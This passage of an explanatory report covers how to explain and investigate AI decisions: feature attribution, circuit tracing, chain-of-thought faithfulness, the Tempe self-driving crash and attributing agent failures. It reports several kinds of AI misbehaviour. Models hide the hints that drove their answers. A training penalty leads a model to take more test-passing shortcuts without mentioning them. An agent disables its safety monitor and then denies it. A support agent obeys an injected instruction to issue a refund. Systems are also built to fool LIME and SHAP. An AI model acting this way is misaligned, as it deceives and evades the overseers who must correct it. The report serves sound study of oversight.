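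Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to divide the output that has three properties: the shares add up, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the division is unique only for a given baseline, which someone has to choose. If the baseline is a person who earns €10,000 and owes the same €25,000, both shares are zero, because that person also scores −1.5. If the baseline is a person who earns €40,000 and owes €25,000, income gets −3 and debt gets nothing.

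A related method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. With the debt-free baseline, it attributes +1.33 to income and −4.83 to debt. These also add up to −3.5, so that property is no reason to prefer one method over the other.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. As already worked out, the refused applicant would have been accepted with debts of about €13,300 or an income of €37,500. An income of €30,000 with debts of €20,000 would also have been enough.

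Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the values least, but which one that is depends on how we weigh a euro of income against a euro of debt. If we weigh them equally and use straight-line distance, the nearest approved applicant earns about €25,400 and owes about €16,900. That counterfactual is of little use to someone on a fixed salary, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several, chosen to suit their circumstances.

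| Method | Comparison | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A tiny change | 0 | −1 |
| LIME | Applicants €2,000 away | 0 | −1 |
| LIME | Applicants €10,000 away | +0.75 | −1.75 |
| Shapley | Earns €10,000, owes nothing | +1 | −4.5 |
| Shapley | Earns €10,000, owes €25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | Earns €40,000, owes €25,000 | −3 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | The nearest approval when one input changes | Up to €37,500 | Down to €13,300 |

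The gradient and LIME figures are in score points per €10,000, and the Shapley figures are in score points. Every row is correct. A pay rise of €1,000 would not have changed the outcome for this applicant, but one of €17,500 would have secured the loan, so whether income mattered depends on which change is considered. Even an explanation with exact numbers is incomplete if it leaves out the comparison.

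### Circuit tracing in language models

A list of influential words may not explain much about a language model's answer, because the model may have combined those words in several steps. Circuit tracing tries to recover those steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) credits the graphs that circuit tracing produces to two 2025 papers, by Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al., and *WASD* (2026) credits the method to Anthropic.

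Researchers first train transcoders, which are networks that imitate the model's blocks of neurons. A transcoder has many units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, which makes each more likely to represent a single concept. To study a prompt, the researchers replace those blocks with the transcoders and add an error term to correct each transcoder's mistakes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the modified model then behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt.

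Researchers next freeze the model's attention and its other nonlinear parts at the values they had on the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that selects which earlier words each word draws on. The frozen model is linear, so the contributions to each feature add up, and software can calculate how much every active feature added to every later one. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output. Software removes the weak links, and people interpret the rest. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts worked out the final circuit.

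Each of these steps leaves something out. The error terms stand for computation that nobody has interpreted, and freezing attention means the graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Features that stayed inactive don't appear. In the loan network, the same procedure would draw a single path, from debt through the unit $h_2$ to the score, and would omit income, although the applicant needed $h_1$ to be active to get the loan.

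A graph can also describe the patched model correctly but be wrong about the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, checks for this by switching off a feature in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. An investigator should expect such a check before relying on a graph.

### The early tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that for a real network there is no true attribution to measure an explanation against. Researchers therefore test for properties that a faithful explanation ought to have.

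One such property is that the explanation should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of an image network with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also tested networks trained on data with shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed both tests. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps after the weights were randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Someone could easily mistake such an outline of a bird for an explanation of how the network recognised it.

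*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the task and the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed.

Another approach is to compare the methods with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods was 0.001. The researchers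 also showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, people either chose arbitrarily, for example by picking a favourite method, or in effect said they didn't know.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a method is wrong, as the loan table illustrates. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether users can draw the conclusions they usually draw. They studied methods whose shares add up to the gap from the baseline and which treat inputs separately when the model does, a class that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether raising an input would raise the output. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct detections, and specificity the guaranteed rate of avoiding false alarms. For networks of moderate complexity,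 the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than a coin toss. The proof leaves the network unchanged near the applicant and alters it far away, where the baseline lies. With the right alteration, an input can get any share at all while the network treats this applicant and similar ones exactly as before.

Both of the mistakes this allows occurred in the loan example. SHAP gave income a score of +1 against the debt-free baseline, although a small pay rise wouldn't have helped. Against another baseline, it gave debt a score of 0, although paying off enough debt would have secured the loan.

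The theorem is about the worst case, so the researchers also tested ordinary trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The researchers recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. With about 20,000 runs, a user could check whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a network's output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

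### What newer work has found

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated, and the program Lean has checked the proof. Suppose a bank uses both gross and net pay as inputs. One trained network may rely on gross pay, and another, equally accurate, on net pay. A faithful ranking has to change if retraining shifts the network's reliance from one input to the other, while a stable ranking is wrong about one of the networks. The bank can avoid this by ranking the two inputs as tied, but then the ranking is no longer complete.

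*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a network with the effects of changing those features directly. The scores were a weak guide to how much a feature mattered, with a correlation of about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for the direction of the effect was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the scores did not show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. That failure would be serious in a letter to an applicant, who wants to know what counted against them.

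*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark that includes synthetic data, found that no single attribution method was best in all conditions, so switching methods isn't a general solution. The paper warns that people who choose a method by its reputation may get explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate".

### Do two analysts find the same circuit?

If a provider included a circuit in its technical documentation, a regulator might ask a second expert to repeat the analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether the second expert would reach the same conclusion. The study applied circuit discovery to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Circuit discovery is an older method related to circuit tracing, and it searches for the subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections responsible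 for a behaviour.

An analyst has to make seven choices, including how to disable a connection, how to measure the damage and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file, giving the circuit's size and the part of the network mainly responsible.

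Two of these statements drawn at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common one, with 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in the late layers. Under the study's most lenient standard, a claim is suitable for filing only if at least 80% of the defensible analyses agree on it.

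When the analyses measured the damage in the same way, the disagreement fell to 59.4%. Much of what remained came from differences in the size of the circuits. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. Among random circuits, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the analyses had found something real, but not enough to establish where the behaviour came from. Any two circuits agreed on which examples they got right hardly more often than chance, so they were not different ways of producing the same result.

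These figures come from one small model and one task, and they exclude over half of the combinations because those produced no circuit. The study doesn't show that newer circuit tracing is equally unstable, but it gives regulators a reason to ask a provider that files a circuit how many other reasonable settings lead to the same claim.

Analysts who agree on every setting may still be asking different questions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) compares a rule that identifies the step at which an agent's outcome became inevitable with one that identifies the step whose own action made the difference. The two rules identified different steps in 52 of 60 runs of an invented four-step task.

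### Explanations that hide the reason

A company may also want the explanation to be wrong. LIME and SHAP explain a model by feeding it artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. Their program discriminates when it receives a real application, but it uses a harmless model when an input looks artificial, so the explanation describes the harmless model.

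*Rule of Thumb* (2026) rebuilt such deceptive systems for credit scoring and criminal justice. In nine of ten experiments, LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive characteristic as the most important input no more than 5% of the time, although the system relied on it. In the tenth, the sensitive characteristic ranked first more often than that, but still less often than a decoy. The paper proposes its own method, which resists some of these attacks.

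A company can mislead people with accurate explanations. The bank could write to the refused applicant, "Compared with a customer who earns €10,000 and has no debts, your income counted in your favour." It could also write, "Compared with a customer who has your debts and earns €40,000, only your income counted against you." Both letters are accurate, and a bank that would rather not discuss how it treats debt can send the second. No single explanation is the right one, so the company can pick one that is hard to contest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable wherever the company and the affected person have opposing interests.

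Much of that freedom disappears if someone else chooses the comparison. A regulator who can run the bank's actual program on real applications, changing one characteristic at a time, doesn't depend on the bank's choice of baseline or on artificial inputs that a program could recognise.

### What the methods are good for

Engineers can use an explanation without fully trusting it, because they can check it against the data. Ribeiro and colleagues had a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, but anyone could confirm it by counting words in the training messages. "Posting" appeared in 22% of them, and 99% of those were about atheism.

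An investigator of the death in the emergency department could work the same way. If an attribution suggests that the program gave little weight to the man's blood pressure, she can rerun version 5.2 with other readings and see whether the priority changes. The attribution saves her from trying every input in turn, but the reruns are her evidence. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) supports this approach. In that paper, the size of the attributions failed to identify the affected decisions, so the audit changes the inputs that can stand in for a protected characteristic and checks whether the result changes.

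Counterfactual explanations are the kind best suited to letters to the public. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and argued that none of this requires opening the black box. A counterfactual doesn't describe the network's inner workings, but one run of the program can show whether the counterfactual is true.

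### Could an unfaithful explanation satisfy the law?

Article 86 of the AI Act requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation and doesn't mention faithfulness. Someone could argue that an explanation is meaningful if it helps the person who receives it, and that the rejected job applicant might benefit from getting project experience even if something else had lowered her score.

But the wrong reason may not help her, since she could spend months gaining experience that won't change her rank. If courts apply the "actually applied" test from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to Article 86, they should accept simplified explanations but not false ones. "Your debts were too high for your income" leaves out nearly all of the loan network's arithmetic but is true of this applicant. A letter that named the wrong factor would be false even if it was helpful, and a bank that copied SHAP's output into its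 letters without testing it couldn't know whether they were true.

The employer could test whether the two-year gap mattered by rerunning the program on her CV without it. If she moved from 84th place to 15th, the gap had kept her out of the 20 that the recruiter read, even if an attribution method had reported otherwise. If she stayed 84th, the gap might still have mattered. The loan applicant's score didn't change after a small pay rise either, even though income was half of the rule.

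## The system's own account of its reasons

An employer whose recruitment program runs on a language model can also ask the model why it ranked an applicant 84th, and the model will produce a fluent answer. Many models also write a chain of thought before they give a result, so an earlier text may exist. Even if both texts contain the sentence "The candidate has no project management experience," they are different kinds of evidence, because the model wrote the chain of thought before it ranked the applicant and the answer afterwards.

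### Reasoning before, answers after

The model uses its chain of thought as input when it produces the ranking, so the chain of thought can be part of the cause. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to the network's activations. Training usually grades the final answer and not the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training has discouraged in answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

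The chain of thought explains the ranking only if it affected the ranking, so that different reasoning could have led to a different rank. It must also include everything else that affected the rank. If the two-year gap in the applicant's CV lowered her rank and the model wrote only about project experience, the text omits the factor she could challenge.

An answer given afterwards comes from a new run of the network, which takes the conversation so far as input and continues it. The answer explains the ranking only if this run draws on whatever produced the ranking. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this, because the model could generate a plausible explanation from the ranking alone. Some services also delete the chain of thought from the conversation before the next question. If someone opens a new session a month later without pasting in the old conversation,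 the model has no record of the event, and its answer can only be a guess.

### Experiments with hints

To check whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need to know the true cause of an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C far more often than chance would explain, the hint caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

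In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then favoured A on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it, almost never mentioning the pattern. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes the same effect when the prompt contains a hint. In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that their reasoning revealed the hint in as few as 25% of cases.

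Those models are old now, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each model received a preference that it could follow in its answer. The researchers measured

$$P(\text{the reasoning states the decision to follow it} \mid \text{the answer follows it}).$$

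In all 15 models this share was lower when the preference was implied than when it was explicit. It was also lower when the preference arrived in the output of a software tool than when the user wrote it. Longer reasoning raised the share in OpenAI's open models but closed neither gap. The lower share for tool output makes agents harder to investigate, because they take in much of their information from files, web pages and other programs.

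The final answer usually reveals even less than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that 87.5% of the chains of thought contained words acknowledging the hint, against 28.6% of the answers. Counting words is a crude method, since the text may mention a hint only to dismiss it, but a log that stores only the answers would lose most of these mentions.

A chain of thought can also look careful but have little effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared a model's reasoning on 100 questions with and without a hint. In the 58 cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning had about as many steps as before, but far fewer of them affected the answer. A reader of the transcript would have seen no obvious sign of this. In the five cases where the model did not follow the hint, the steps seemed to matter as much as they did without a hint,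 but five cases are too few to establish that.

None of these percentages carries over to a triage program or a recruitment tool. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier tests that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model.

### Asking the model afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested both kinds of text in one experiment. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then planted a sentence in each model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. Some reasons were extreme ("I hate human") and others were plausible, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the models why they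 hadn't mentioned him.

| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still had the expected item | Later answers that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, the expected item appeared in over 99% of lists, so the chain of thought clearly can influence the answer. The models' later explanations were much worse evidence, because they often gave an unrelated reason, such as a diversity of fields.

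The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after all 30,000 lists, including those that still contained the item. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the plausible reason in as many as 63% of the cases where it left the item out (35.3 out of 56.4). The same correction barely changes the 1.0% for Qwen3-8B. Models may also treat planted sentences differently from their own.

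When a system's explanation leaves out the real cause, the text alone can't show why. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, the run that produced the explanation may never have used the cause, or may have used it without the text mentioning it. Researchers have to examine the computation to tell which happened.

They can, however, test some of the reasons a model gives. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer quiz questions by choosing among short profiles, mostly of films and people. Each model then named an option it had ruled out and a fact missing from that option's profile. Rastogi added the fact to the profile and asked again. In one group of three models, this affected the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The result did not hold up with three other models, or when the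 original three chose among six options instead of four.

About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An employer who copied such an answer into a rejection letter could tell the applicant that her CV lacks something it contains, though anyone could catch that error by reading the CV.

Larger models do better on some of these tests. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt had the models base the edit on a rationale, the edits came closer to those a person would choose but changed the decision less often.

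A frank explanation is no more reliable than a defensive one. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed an author's age from a text, then learned the real age and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of the 114 mentioned stereotypes, but it also relied on those stereotypes more than any other model.

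### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The case for trusting a chain of thought depends partly on not rewarding or penalising it during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google had wanted to penalise shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a programming model might make a test pass without repairing the fault.

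Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning then fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also records a 26% increase in signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions during the run. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

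Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned about 89 of them in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the model would take 126 at the end and mention about 80, leaving 46 unmentioned. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a drop of about 10%, even though the total had risen by about a quarter.

Google's run was small and not part of any product. OpenAI also accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, and found no clear sign that they had become harder to monitor. It couldn't rule out subtler effects and still expects enough pressure of this kind to make models harder to monitor. A little of this grading may therefore be harmless, but an investigator should ask the provider whether training rewarded or punished anything the model wrote in its reasoning.

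Even without such accidents, this evidence may be getting weaker. In January, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still described chains of thought as often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

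Some researchers have tried to reverse this. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) adjusted the activations of three small models so that they more often acknowledged the hints they used, without using hints more often. This could improve future records, but it can't correct a chain of thought already written.

### An agent that denied what it had done

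In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor during a routine programming task and then told the user that it hadn't. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguard but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it.

OpenAI could establish that the denial was false because the removal had left evidence outside the agent's own account. The company thinks the behaviour may be a "benign" form of excessive persistence. It still has no "satisfying explanation", even though it has the model's weights and presumably the chain of thought. A bank or hospital that rents a model as an online service would have much less evidence to examine.

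### The comparison with human witnesses

People often give reasons that did not influence their choices, as the shoppers did when explaining why they preferred one of several identical stockings. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. They then secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Hao and colleagues' models behaved in much the same way.

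*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that it's a mistake to expect a language model to describe its own mechanism. People don't report the activity of their neurons either. They offer reasons that, if true, would make sense of what they said. This is a fair reply to the claim that language models can't explain themselves at all, but it isn't enough for an incident file, because a reason can make sense of an act without having caused it.

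Courts still use human testimony, including testimony about motives, but they check it. Lawyers cross-examine the witness, lying under oath is a crime, and judges compare the account with documents and with what the person did. Courts often give more weight to a note made at the time than to a recollection at trial, which is some reason to prefer a system's chain of thought to its later answer.

Investigators can't rely on the threat of punishment to make a language model truthful. Cross-examination works better in one respect, because an investigator can ask a model the same question a thousand times in different words, and it won't remember the earlier attempts. But matching answers aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same weights and may all contain the same mistake. A model's answers about right and wrong can also differ from its conduct, as the UK AI Security Institute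 found when it questioned Claude Mythos 5.

### What weight the account can bear

A damaging reason in a chain of thought is worth taking seriously. If the recruitment model wrote "two-year gap, probably unreliable, rank lower" before ranking the applicant, the employer has strong grounds to suspect that the gap affected the ranking and to test this by changing the CV.

Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a model did or did not take a shortcut, and the chain of thought mentions none. If the model leaves a share $s$ of its shortcuts unmentioned and never mentions one it didn't take, then

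$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

If $s$ is 11.2%, as at the start of Google's run, the probability falls from 50% to about 10%. If it is 36.4%, as at the end, the probability falls only to 27%. If a model left 75% unmentioned, as in the worst of the 2025 hint results, the probability would still be 43%, and the investigator would have learned almost nothing from the clean transcript. She will rarely know $s$ for the system she is investigating, so she shouldn't close a line of inquiry because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

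An investigator also needs the original chain of thought. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders can't read their chains of thought. A deployer may have only a summary, or nothing. A summary written by another model can leave out reasons beyond those already missing from the chain of thought. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't mention chains of thought, so the investigator should ask the provider early whether it kept the original.

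Investigators should record any answer the system gives after an incident as a lead, along with the exact question, the model version and whether the model could read the earlier conversation and reasoning. If the answer concerns something that left a trace, such as whether a monitor was still running, they should give the trace more weight than the answer. If the system gives a reason for its action, they should not record that reason as the cause until a test on the same version supports it.

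## From a record of events to a cause

An investigator who asks why the triage program gave a dying man a 4 is looking for the cause of a single event. She can learn from the hospital's log what went into the program, what came out and when, and from the provider's tests that version 5.2 tends to underrate back pain. But several causes could have produced the same log, and the weakness with back pain may have played no part. If the man's blood pressure reading never reached the network, a version without that weakness might also have given him a 4. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls this kind of inquiry single-incident causal analysis and describes AI incident analysis as a "nascent" field.

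### Change one thing

The usual counterfactual test for a cause is to change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. An investigator can often do this with software. She can run version 5.2 on the man's data with the missing blood pressure restored, and if the priority changes from 4 to 1, the missing reading was a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, drawing on work by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It counts a step as responsible for a failure if replacing that step and rerunning everything after it turns the failure into a success.

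The test can miss causes. Suppose the reading was missing and the network would have ignored it anyway. Restoring the reading alone changes nothing, and neither does repairing the network alone, because the man gets his 1 only if someone does both. An investigator who tried one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither fault was a cause.

It can also find more causes than anyone wanted, as it does in the best-documented fatal accident involving a self-driving test car.

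### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest public account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators the car's recorded data, which they used to establish the sequence of events to a tenth of a second.

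| Seconds before impact | What the system took the woman for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
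| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases because the company worried about false alarms. After that second, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently. The operator, whose phone had been streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

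The wrong labels came from the perception system, the part of such cars that usually relies on neural networks. The wrong predictions also depended on rules that Uber's engineers had chosen. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the positions it had recorded and treated the woman as a new object. With those positions, it might have detected that something was moving steadily across the road, even without a correct label. The software also wasn't designed to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

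The investigators had three counterfactual tests to draw on:

- Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own automatic braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking enabled, in 20 variations of the woman's walk. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.
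- Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, braked more than four seconds before it, and avoided her.
- The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Uber's rerun is the least informative about causes, because the new software differed in several ways at once. It kept the woman's earlier positions, allowed for people crossing anywhere, no longer waited a second before braking, and labelled her correctly. The rerun shows that better software could have avoided the crash, but not which improvement was responsible.

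Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved her, because when the software recognised the danger, stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Another rule prevented the car from braking hard unless that would avoid the collision. If Uber had removed both rules, the car would at least have hit her more slowly.

Working brakes from Volvo, better software from Uber or an attentive operator might each have prevented the death, so all three could count as causes, and the counterfactual test doesn't rank them. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. This ranking is a judgement about what matters for preventing the next crash,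 and the agency does not assign legal blame.

The investigation explained much less about the labels. The NTSB links them to the lack of any provision for jaywalkers, but also writes that the system could identify pedestrians. The missing provision helps explain the bad predictions, but not why the system first labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The agency treated misidentification as a limitation that Uber should have expected and guarded against, which was enough for safety recommendations. An engineer who wanted to know what in the sensor data produced the label "vehicle" would have needed further tests on the perception system.

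This was an American investigation of an experimental car more than eight years ago, and the AI Act did not apply to it. It was also a fairly easy case, because people could read the rules that turned a label into a braking decision. In an agent built on a language model, the network also produces the decisions.

### Finding the step that mattered

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent retrieves the order, decides to refund the money, runs the refund command and confirms the payment. The refund command is easy to find in the log, but the agent had settled on the refund one step earlier, so fixing only the command would not correct the decision that led to it.

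An easy way to look for the decisive step is to have another language model read the log. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which the decisive step is known, Shah puts the best early accuracy at about 14%. By October 2026, *DeFA* (2026) had reached 52.7%, and it did better on the text portion of a newer test set. Errors near the start of a run can be especially hard to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that for one agent system, Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third, though for two other systems the position of the error made little difference.

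Even a more accurate reader would see only what happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a finished transcript can't show whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a point mid-run, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue. They accept a less demanding method only if someone has checked it against cases tested this way.

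Because a language model samples its output at random, one rerun proves little. Shah therefore resamples a step many times, lets the agent continue each time, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. But this also resamples every later step, which can make the result badly misleading.

### Four steps, two measurements

Mahale illustrates this with an invented chain of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. Suppose the agent is assessing a loan application and a 1 counts against the applicant.

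- The greeting step has no influence on the result.
- The retrieval step fetches the credit record and produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. This is the decisive step.
- The formatting step has no influence either.
- The filing step copies the retrieval result nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise.

With $r$ for the retrieval result and $f$ for the filing result, the final score is

$$y = 0.5\,r + 0.5\,f.$$

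In the run under investigation, both were 1, so the score was 1.

Suppose the investigator redraws one step and every step after it. If she starts with the retrieval, it comes out 0 half the time, and the average score falls to 0.5, an effect of −0.5. If she starts with the greeting, she also redraws the retrieval, which comes later, so the average again falls to 0.5. The useless greeting therefore appears to have the same effect as the credit record. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so running it more often doesn't help.

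The remedy is to reuse the random draws from the original run, so that if the filing step copied in that run, it also copies in the rerun. Redrawing the greeting then changes nothing, but redrawing the retrieval still lowers the average to 0.5.

| Step | Effect with fresh luck | Effect with the original luck |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Formatting | −0.05 | 0 |
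| Filing | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The −0.05 arises because a redrawn filing step gives 1 only nine times in ten when the retrieval is fixed at 1, which makes the average score 0.95.

The second method can also mislead, because the filing step reverses the retrieval result in about one run in ten. In such a run, the retrieval might give 1 and the filing 0, for a score of 0.5. If the investigator changes the retrieval to 0 and reuses the same random draws, the filing step reverses the result again and gives 1. The score is still 0.5, so the retrieval has a measured effect of exactly zero even though it was the decisive step. She can reveal this cancellation by holding the filing result at 0, since changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 then lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.

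Exact cancellation requires both routes from the retrieval to the score to carry equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings and found no exact zeros. But an investigator with a single real run won't know the weights, so she can't use a measured effect of zero to rule out a step as a cause. The measured effect is also zero for any step at which the model always makes the same choice, whether or not that step was a cause, because resampling it never produces anything different.

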